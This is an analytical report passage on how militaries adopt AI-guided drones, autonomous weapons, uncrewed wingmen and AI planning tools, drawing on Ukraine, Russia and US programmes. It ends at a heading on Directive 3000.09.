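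Onboard software can help at several points in the flight. Visual navigation estimates the drone's position without GPS by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain. It works best at high altitude, where satellite pictures provide a good reference, so it suits long-range drones better than FPV drones flying just above the trees. Target recognition marks and labels objects in the video. By early 2025 its average range in combat was about one kilometre, up from 300 metres.

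Terminal guidance steers a drone during the last part of its flight. In the version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. The pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, and losing the link after that matters much less. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test, watched by a reporter, in which the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone chased a moving car by itself. The company's software controls the last 500 metres of the flight.

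Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands between drone and pilot without a radio signal. An army that can get enough of these drones has less need for AI terminal guidance.

### Why units keep the pilot

The Fourth Law's module goes where an FPV drone's front camera normally sits. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day. Installation can take longer. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, needs manual adjustment for each new drone, and the whole process can take up to a month, but engineers do this work. The unit keeps its pilots, its commanders and its way of choosing targets, and more of its drones reach their targets.

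Removing the pilot would be a much bigger change. Someone still has to fly the drone to the right area, search for a target and decide whether it is worth attacking. To do this alone, the software would have to tell a working tank from a wrecked one or an inflatable decoy, and a soldier from a civilian. The unit's commander would also need new procedures for deciding where a drone may attack anything it recognizes as a target, keeping friendly troops out of that area and establishing who is responsible for a mistake.

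Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting in 2026. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. But Ukraine would also need many pilots if autonomous systems fit poorly with how its forces are organized, so we can't tell from the number of pilots which explanation matters more.

### What a guidance module is worth

The most widely quoted figure for AI guidance comes from the CSIS report, which says the technology raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. It does not describe a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without AI guidance. "Reaching" a target is also a loose standard. Ukrainian forces expect the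 drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

Steckler puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $300, while CSIS reported $50 to $100 a year earlier. The figures may refer to different versions.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much the module could save. The cost per target reached is the price of one drone divided by the share of drones that arrive. The $500 price for a drone without the module is an assumption, since Steckler says only that most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The success rates are midpoints of the ranges in the CSIS report, such as 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots without AI. The estimate leaves out wages, training and the drones pilots lose before they find a target.

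| Case | Price of drone and module | Share reaching the target | Cost per target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Ordinary pilot, $300 module | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |
| Ordinary pilot, $75 module | $575 | 75% | $767 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no module | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |

For an ordinary pilot, the $300 module cuts the cost by about two-thirds, and it would pay for itself at any price below $2,000. For a highly skilled pilot the saving is small, and it disappears if the module costs more than about $440. If guided drones are less precise, so that those that arrive disable their targets only half as often as manually flown ones, a guided attack costs the equivalent of $2,133. That is still cheaper than an attack by the ordinary pilot without a module, but more expensive than one by the expert.

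At these rates, an ordinary pilot who flies 20 drones reaches 3 targets without the module and 15 with it. For an army with plenty of cheap drones but too few trained pilots, this gain is probably worth more than the money saved.

Russia and Ukraine adopted AI guidance for drones quickly. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet attack drones in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated similar technology in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In August 2025 its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said AI was "in use virtually everywhere", though it could make mistakes. By October 2026 dozens of units were flying an autonomous drone from just one company, The Fourth Law.

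None of these sources gives the share of attacks that use terminal guidance, so it is uncertain whether most of the intended units use it regularly. Even so, the guidance modules, which are hardware that has to survive jamming and bad weather, spread widely within about two years, while the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and weapons, which is largely software, remained incomplete. This is evidence against the idea that militaries always adopt software first. It is weaker evidence that organizational fit speeds adoption, because the modules' low price and Ukraine's fight for survival could also explain their spread.

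### Autonomy on each side in late 2026

Ukrainian forces normally still have a person pick the target. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). *Line Crossed?* also reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed an exception, a one-off test about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. More recently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

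Ukraine is also extending autonomy to jobs other than attack. In October 2026, a Ukrainian ground robot drove 19 kilometres on its own to deliver supplies near Kharkiv, the first such mission for its regiment, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

Russia has gone further towards removing the operator. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence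 details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, so Russia's use of the V2U was still on an experimental scale by comparison.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, and it had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. Ukrainian experts who read its code think an operator had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. It exploded before reaching the station because, according to The Insider, it failed to steer around a nearby building.

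Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons, although New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering at the end of the flight, but not how well the software chooses targets. The crash in Zaporizhzhia suggests that the software still had trouble with basic flying.

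Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that autonomously guided Russian drones struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find and attack targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that electronic warfare could not bring down or redirect the drones over Kyiv. According to Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, if something does knock a drone off course, it strikes wherever it is.

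So far, both armies have adopted these uses in the predicted order. Meduza notes that both had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets a person had chosen. Autonomous attack weapons, which scored 4, were still in trials or limited use.

The Russian cases suggest, however, that this score is too low for long-range drone attacks on fixed sites. The crew may only program a route and launch the drone, so their work hardly changes if software chooses which part of a fuel depot to hit. That use might score 7 or 8, because the crew keeps its task and status and the computers are cheap. This score is assigned after the fact, but it leads to a testable prediction that autonomous attack should become routine first against fixed sites far behind the front, and only later against vehicles and soldiers near friendly troops. A force that cares about civilian deaths would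 still have a reason to hold back, but Bondar notes that such deaths have not stopped Russia's deployments.

### What war speeds up

Steckler argues that a war for national survival removes most barriers to adoption. In peacetime, an officer who approves a bad weapon gets the blame, while the harm from waiting is hard to see. That harm becomes obvious when a country is losing soldiers and territory every day. Leaders provide money, officials shorten their reviews (as Ukraine's did for uncrewed systems), and commanders tolerate failures. Asked about the risk of new equipment failing at the front, one Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach is easier to take with a $500 drone than with a helicopter.

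But Ukraine also shows that a threat to survival does not remove resistance immediately. Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Steckler that people at the highest levels first resisted FPV drones because they seemed low-tech. Despite having been wrong about those, they later resisted fibre-optic drones for the same reason, and Russia gained an early advantage. Leaders gave way when troops at the front demanded the drones and the alternative was to lose more ground. The nation's survival was at stake the whole time, so the threat alone cannot explain when leaders changed their minds. Visible losses and pressure from the troops seem to have mattered more.

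Much of the pressure for change came from front-line units rather than the political leaders Posen emphasized or the senior officers in Rosen's account. Bondar describes something similar in Russia, where civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in "garage" workshops. The state paid for mass production only after the design had worked in combat. Private drone schools added new models to their courses faster than the army's schools did. What soldiers and volunteers are building may therefore be a better guide to wartime adoption than ministry plans.

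The war probably sped the adoption of AI guidance most by first giving both armies large numbers of drone pilots. When the guidance modules were ready, the armies had already made the hardest organizational change.

### What war cannot fix quickly

Even after years of war, Ukraine and Russia have not been able to replace their foreign suppliers of drone parts. Ukraine still cannot build its drones entirely without Chinese parts, although China has banned sales of important drone components to it. Russia depends on foreign electronics. Bondar examined data on 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and found that US companies supplied more than half of them, including 57 percent of the processors, despite sanctions. Both countries have found ways to keep buying, but a country whose enemy controlled the supply of motors or batteries could be in a much worse position.

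Training people also takes time. FPV pilots who get a day's instruction in the guidance software still need months to learn to fly, because they must get the drone close enough to lock on. More complex equipment takes longer to learn. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots started training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and crashes during that time were linked to pilot error.

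A forecast can account for war without using it to excuse every failed prediction. The analyst scores a use as before, then identifies what is delaying it and whether the force is at peace, in a limited war or fighting for survival. A fight for survival should greatly shorten delays caused by approvals, budgets or distrust, but have much less effect on delays caused by missing parts, untrained people or software that doesn't yet work. A limited war should have a weaker effect because the government can still tolerate delay. If a force fighting for survival has a working, affordable system and enough trained people but leaves the system unused for years, this version of the forecast is wrong.

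### American drones that moved quickly, and their parts

The United States has shown that a force can field hardware quickly even when its survival is not threatened. LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone that its makers reverse engineered from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The contract came before the 2026 war, so the war cannot have caused the fast start.

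Several things probably made LUCAS easier to field than most new weapons. Iran and Russia had already shown that the basic design worked. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, was much smaller than the usual contractors, and it won the work through a programme set up in 2022 to speed up purchases. LUCAS also threatens few careers, because it flies one way into a target and so does a job close to that of a cruise missile. It is a good example of fast fielding, but whether it also counts as adoption depends on how many military units come to train with it and use it regularly. Steckler says it is unclear how many of the drones SpektreWorks can make.

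The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is trying to buy many more small drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first competition. Their Shrike 10 Fiber scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. The drone uses a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, so its win is stronger evidence of the value of wartime manufacturing experience than of the value of AI. The result also suggests that the United States can save time by buying from a country that has already learned from its mistakes in combat.

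Buying from allies does not remove the dependence on China. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list, Blue UAS, still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Steckler quotes one manufacturer's estimate that drones are "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States because of limits on Chinese components in weapons. Wages add to the gap. An average worker at one Ukrainian manufacturer earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

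American companies are much stronger in the processors that run onboard AI, which both Russia and Ukraine use. So the United States could probably mass-produce guidance modules before it could build enough drones without Chinese parts to carry them.

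## Units built around autonomous systems

Ukraine and Russia could add AI guidance to their drones quickly because they already had drone pilots. Uses that require a force to train people and form units first should take much longer. On the checklist, units built around autonomous drones scored 2 out of 10, and teaming drones with fighters scored 4. American forces have been slow to adopt both, although some of the delays had little to do with organization.

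### What teams and swarms require

Crewed-uncrewed teaming takes several forms. A helicopter crew may use a drone to look over a hill and mark a target. An uncrewed wingman is a jet that flies with a crewed fighter and carries out tasks the fighter's pilot assigns. A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work, so one person can direct many of them.

Steckler describes the general problems of fitting drones into military units. The table applies them to each arrangement.

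| Requirement | Helicopter and drone | Fighter and uncrewed wingman | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | One commander who can assign tasks to both, and a rule on who controls the drone | A decision on whether wingmen belong to fighter squadrons or to a unit that lends them out | A person who sets the group's goal and limits and can call it off |
| Training | Crews who can use the drone's video while flying | Pilots who know what they can safely delegate | Operators who supervise a group instead of steering one drone |
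| Airspace | Low-level routes clear of artillery fire | Rules for flying near crewed jets, including after a lost link | A way to separate many drones at once from other aircraft |
| Radio spectrum | A reliable video link to the cockpit | A link that resists jamming | Links between the drones as well as to the operator |
| Supply | Launch equipment and spares that keep up with the helicopters | Fuel, weapons and mechanics at the fighters' airfields | Large stocks of drones, batteries and launchers |

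Airspace control may be the hardest of these to expand. Human controllers now keep aircraft apart by procedure, such as reserving an altitude or area for each. This is manageable with a few helicopters but much harder when hundreds of drones share the sky with artillery shells. Signals officers have a similar problem with frequencies, since a force's jammers can cut off its own drones. Interference and friendly fire are common on the crowded Ukrainian front.

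The training burden depends on the machine. American soldiers who operate more advanced drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions, while Marine Corps courses on small drones last two to fifteen days. Supply gets harder with every model a force adds, and the American armed forces don't yet have a system for tracking, storing and moving huge numbers of batteries in harsh conditions.

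Uncrewed ships need a different kind of support. Austin Gray, an executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds them, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake. Sailors would clean it out and check for damage, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to do so. In June 2026 a House committee drafted a bill to push Navy leaders towards a clear strategy for such vessels (Williams, 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*).

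Swarms also face a technical obstacle. The Pentagon's AI strategy lists AI-powered swarms among its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to the War Department. But the swarms tried in Ukraine still need at least one pilot, and enemies can jam the links between the drones. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells drone autonomy and so has little reason to play the technology down, called the state of swarming "overstated". Since swarms don't yet work well, their absence from ordinary units is weak evidence of how well they would fit into those units' organization.

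### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones is a better test because people steered both, so the Army did not have to wait for better AI. In Iraq in 2006, its 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters from the 82nd Airborne Division. Jamie LaValley, then an Apache pilot, felt he was seeing "the future of warfare". Colonel A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said the pairing raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, which would mean up to three-quarters fewer failures. But Ball was judging his own brigade's work, and the figures are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success.

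Task Force ODIN used armed and unarmed drones for jobs that helicopters did badly, such as watching one place continuously or relaying radio messages over the horizon. It assigned aircraft to suit each mission and kept changing its equipment and software as it learned.

The programme the Army began in 2014 was much less ambitious. To replace the OH-58 scout helicopters it was retiring, the Army put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. It chose the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and the manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache, whose pilot could take control of the drone. The Shadow's job was to find and mark targets for Apaches firing from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality", and it seems nobody asked whether the Apache pilots should change their thinking too.

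The Shadow would have disappointed even an enthusiastic unit. It took much longer to launch than an Apache and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls were poorly integrated into the cockpit, and crews who were already busy had to look away from their own sensors to deal with technical problems. Some units eventually went to war without their Shadows. One company commander explained that better surveillance aircraft were already available in the war zone.

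These faults explain why crews stopped using the drone, but not why the Army chose an ageing surveillance aircraft for the role or kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler, who served in the programme, blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. He says the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the programme's end, the Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing.

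The case complicates the prediction. The programme fit Army aviation because it made the drone a helper for helicopter pilots and left their status and critical task alone. Good fit probably helped the Army start the programme and keep it going, but it could not make the Shadow useful. The experience in Iraq also suggests that Apache crews had no fixed objection to drones that helped them. The Army did not try a drone unit that took over their missions, which would have been a harder test of their attitude.

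### Replicator

The Pentagon designed Replicator to get around slow purchasing and deliver thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade attack drones at roughly $100,000 each. For the price of one Switchblade, a Ukrainian unit could buy more than a hundred ordinary attack drones.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, had used money already in the services' budgets instead of asking for a separate fund, because she hoped to deliver faster without "new bureaucracy". But the services controlled that money and insisted on using their existing types of contract. A committee of the services also chose the aircraft, which left decisions to uniformed officers who may have lacked the technical knowledge. Steckler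 adds that American industry lacked the capacity to produce drones in large numbers.

The drones that did arrive also had problems. Limited early testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly.

Replicator is weaker evidence for the prediction than its reputation suggests. Most of the shortfall occurred in fielding, before units could accept or reject the drones. The services' control over contracts and selection was a kind of organizational resistance, but it could have slowed truck purchases just as much. The lack of new doctrine would have mattered more if thousands of drones had arrived on time.

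The Pentagon has since put whole categories of equipment under single purchasing executives, which should reduce the divided responsibility that slowed the Switchblade. It has also abolished its formal process for deciding what the forces need. That should save time, but manufacturers may now find it harder to tell what to build, and the services may buy drones that can't work together.

### Uncrewed wingmen for fighters

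Large autonomous aircraft face fewer technical obstacles than small drones because they can carry better computers and sensors. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. In August 2026, Steckler judged that the computing and sensors an aircraft like the YFQ-44A needs were probably achievable very soon.

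How to organize units around the aircraft is less settled. In 2025 the Air Force picked Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home of a first unit to keep wingmen ready for deployment. It said the unit would not have to fly many daily sorties because the aircraft are semi-autonomous. Flying less saves fuel and reduces wear, but fighter squadrons build skill and reputation by flying. An officer who looks after jets that mostly stay on the ground may have trouble competing for promotion with one who flies every week. Pilots who rarely train with the wingmen may also be slow to trust them.

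Uncrewed wingmen fit an air force better than autonomous fighters would, because a pilot remains in charge of the formation. They should therefore become routine before any aircraft that replaces the pilot. Test flights and the choice of a base are early steps towards fielding. Adoption would require ordinary fighter squadrons to train with the wingmen regularly and have procedures for using them in combat.

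Steckler thinks the technical difference between large and small drones may split the American force. The Army's SkyFoundry project aims to make or buy millions of drones within two to three years. Steckler expects that operators would still control most of the cheap ones, and that the force would have far fewer large autonomous machines. The operators would need new units and training even though their drones contained little AI.

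### Plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026 the Pentagon began trying to build the missing organization directly. US Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, announced an autonomous warfare command in April. Seapower's *SOUTHCOM Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* describes plans to use drones against drug cartels and in disaster relief. Those missions offer useful practice, but cartels cannot jam drones on the scale the Russian army can.

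About a week later, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", a lasting headquarters under one of the existing commands, DefenseScoop reported. On 30 September he announced a larger plan, an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

In the US military, the services recruit, train and equip people, and combatant commands use them in operations. A command with service-like powers would do some of both. US Special Operations Command is the nearest precedent, since it buys specialized equipment for its forces but depends on the services to recruit and promote them.

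A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. In an open letter, they proposed giving front-line units more control over what the Pentagon buys. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) says they will measure success by the time from an operational problem to a fielded solution that can be expanded. That is a sensible answer to Replicator's purchasing problems, but it doesn't measure whether units adopt the systems once they are fielded.

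On 30 November West and Strasiser set deadlines in a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- By 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialities) in robotics.
- By 31 December, discuss the proposed purchasing and service-like powers with Congress.
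- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump the nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can do its job in a basic form.

The full plan needs a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a provision to its annual defence bill that would allow a robotic and autonomous systems command but not require one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee considered creating a new service or leaving the work to the existing ones before it settled on a command. The command would have some powers over testing and could buy small amounts directly from the market. If Congress passes no law, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably set up a headquarters that way, but he can't delegate powers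 that only Congress can give him.

The money is just as uncertain. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office, started with $225 million, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for it was $54.6 billion. That is more than the request for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that nearly all the new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The command's start-up money was also to come from a reconciliation bill, and Myers (2026) reported in late October that its passage was in doubt, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

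Even if the bill passes, a single large payment would suit purchases better than careers, which need money for salaries and schools every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* similarly argues, more generally, that progress depends on steady annual increases in defence spending. It recommends nearly $92 billion more than the administration's ordinary request for areas that include drones.

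### Whether a command can create careers and doctrine

The announcement seems to fit Posen's account of innovation, in which worried political leaders intervene from outside. Hegseth pointed to Ukraine and gave the preparatory work to people from outside the normal chain of service headquarters. Such intervention can quickly produce a commander, a staff and a budget request.

Career paths take longer to establish, as Rosen's account would suggest. Hegseth said the services were phasing in new job specialities for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The Army already has new robotics technicians, the subject of *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026). The head of Special Forces training told Tucker that autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. A job that changes constantly is harder to write into a syllabus or a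 promotion board's instructions than one with fixed skills.

American officers usually serve more than twenty years before they can become generals, so a lieutenant who enters a robotics career in 2027 would reach that rank around 2050. Between the world wars, the Navy avoided a similar wait by teaching experienced officers to fly. Ernest King earned his wings at 48 and William Halsey at 52, and both later held high command in the Second World War. The new command could similarly retrain promising majors and colonels, provided that the move did not hurt their chances of promotion. The services will largely decide whether it does, because they run the promotion boards.

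Congress helped the carrier aviators by reserving certain commands for them. An equivalent law might require drone brigade commanders to have served in a drone unit. None of the deadlines in the November memo concerns promotions or reserved commands, so the specialities could become jobs that people leave when they want to advance.

The command's approved mission stresses building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems and leaves out doctrine, though Hegseth mentioned doctrine in his speech. Front-line units with money to experiment may well work out good tactics, but someone then has to compare their results and teach them to everyone else. The interwar Navy had the Naval War College and an experimental carrier for this purpose, and still took about twenty years. A year is enough to set up a headquarters and perhaps an experimental unit, but it seems too short to develop tested doctrine,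 especially in a system where, as Steckler notes, the Army needed twelve years to replace its fitness test.

### The risk of isolating drones from the services

Critics of the Senate's version think that a separate command could slow adoption. Most combatant commands are responsible for a region or a function, but this one would be responsible for a class of tools. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that many robotic systems will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, so the services should distribute them down to the lowest levels.

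David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank that weapons companies help fund, has a related objection. He worries that central control would make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them and create a "seam in command and control" that an enemy could exploit. If an infantry brigade's reconnaissance drones belonged to another headquarters, the brigade might have to request them during a battle and would have less reason to train with them beforehand.

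Other critics worry more about cost and self-interest. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects the command to duplicate existing offices at a time when the Pentagon has considered reducing its combatant commands from eleven to eight. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that it would act as "a sales team" for autonomous systems. He may be right, but a new technology may need such an advocate. The Navy benefited when Admiral Moffett's bureau promoted naval aviation at the expense of battleships.

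Moffett's aviators stayed in the Navy, however, while Britain's naval aviators moved to a separate air force. The American plan for drones has elements of both arrangements. Hegseth said that each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). That could keep the specialists close to the units they support. But if the new headquarters took over most of the drones and the budget, service leaders would be more likely to treat autonomy as somebody else's job.

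Ukraine shows that a military can create a separate drone branch and still leave drones with its other units. It formed the Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024 as a branch with its own units, but ordinary brigades kept their drone units too. The new branch brought together some of the most experienced crews, while infantry commanders could still use drones without asking another branch for them. Russia set up a similar force in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, according to congressional officials, both examples influenced the Senate's proposal.

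Ukraine also developed drone units and tactics before creating a new branch for them, the reverse of the order the Pentagon has planned. By 2024, its soldiers and volunteers had been doing this work through two years of full-scale war, so the branch could draw on experienced people. Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the invasion, expanded a small drone unit into a brigade and took command of the whole branch in June 2025. A peacetime promotion system would hardly have allowed such a rise in three years.

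Ukraine's experience casts some doubt on the prediction's timing, because a force fighting for survival created new units and careers far faster than the history of American carriers would suggest. Those units used drones steered by people, so the example doesn't show how quickly a force could build units around machines that choose their own actions. It also only partly supports the American plan. A central command seems able to strengthen existing drone units, but the Pentagon wants one partly to create such units, and few American officers have commanded them in a major war.

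## Which decisions are delegated to machines and which are kept for people

An armed force may leave a machine's abilities unused for two reasons. It may be unable to integrate the system, as when Replicator's drones reached American units without any doctrine for using them. Or it may have a working system and trained users but forbid the machine to make a particular decision, as Ukraine does, at least officially, with fully autonomous targeting at the end of an attack.

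The distinction between withheld authority and a lack of trained officers and units matters for a forecast because a minister can lift a prohibition in a day, while training officers and forming units takes years. The clearest sign that a force is withholding authority is an automatic mode that it has installed and knows how to use but keeps switched off. A prohibition on a machine that doesn't yet work is much weaker evidence, because the force gives up nothing by imposing it.

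### Automatic missile defence

Armed forces have let machines make some lethal decisions for more than forty years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without an order once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis, which connects a warship's radar to its longer-range missiles, has several settings. In the most automatic, the ship fires at anything that matches criteria the crew has entered, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone intervenes. The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval.

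Militaries usually delegate these decisions to machines because people have too little time to make them. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and at 800 metres per second in about 30. The Phalanx covers only the last kilometre or two, which leaves a few seconds to respond. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

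Automatic fire needed more than speed to be acceptable. The targets are missiles and aircraft, usually over open water with few civilians nearby. People on board the ship that the system protects decide when to switch it on, and they can switch it off. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the crew can make the judgment in advance, because almost anything that flies at a warship in that way is worth shooting down. The guns also left the captain in command and threatened nobody's career.

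Those conditions were less fully met during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when thousands of friendly aircraft flew in the airspace that Patriot batteries were defending. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and it had received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Soon afterwards an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar was tracking the jet, attacked a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

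The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine enemy ballistic missile attacks in the campaign and about 41,000 coalition sorties. With that many friendly flights, even a system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The board found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

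People made the final decision to shoot down the Tornado, but they had little time and hardly any information that did not come from the computer.

### Plans drafted by software

Planning an operation takes hours or days, so people have time to take part. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into analysing the mission, developing several courses of action (possible plans for carrying it out), testing them and choosing one.

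Suppose a brigade has orders to seize a river crossing by dawn. A language model could read the orders and list the tasks, deadlines and restrictions. Other software could combine maps, weather and intelligence reports to estimate where the enemy is and what it will probably do. A planning program would then generate options, such as a direct assault, a crossing further upstream or a night landing by helicopter. A simulation would run each option against the expected enemy response and estimate losses, fuel use and time. The staff would correct the drafts, and the commander would choose a plan. Park and colleagues stress the importance of the intelligence step, because a wrong prediction of the enemy's actions can spoil every plan based on it.

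Their paper proposes a design and does not describe a working system. They warn that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature existing systems are. The widely used Maven Smart System can propose courses of action, but most public evidence of its use concerns choosing targets and weapons for strikes. Thunderforge, a planning tool for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific, began as a prototype contract with the company Scale AI in March 2025.

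In an Air Force experiment that year, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said not all of the software's plans were workable. If officers needed even ten minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 100 minutes, far longer than the staff took to write three. The software would then save time only if it produced fewer, better plans or if the staff could reject bad ones quickly.

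Commanders have good reasons to accept such drafts but choose the plan themselves. Someone has to decide how many soldiers the crossing is worth, and that depends on the purpose of the whole campaign. A commander may also know that a battalion is exhausted although its records show it at full strength, and the commander answers for the result. But professional pride could produce the same behaviour, because commanders see choosing the plan as their purpose.

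How commanders handle smaller decisions could help show why they keep some decisions from software. A commander who lets software assign routine artillery missions but keeps the main plan is probably reserving the difficult judgments for people. One who insists on making routine choices that software has repeatedly made better is more likely to be protecting their own role. In both cases, the software's drafts still influence the decision, because a commander who picks from three options may never think of a fourth that the software left out.

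### What Directive 3000.09 requires

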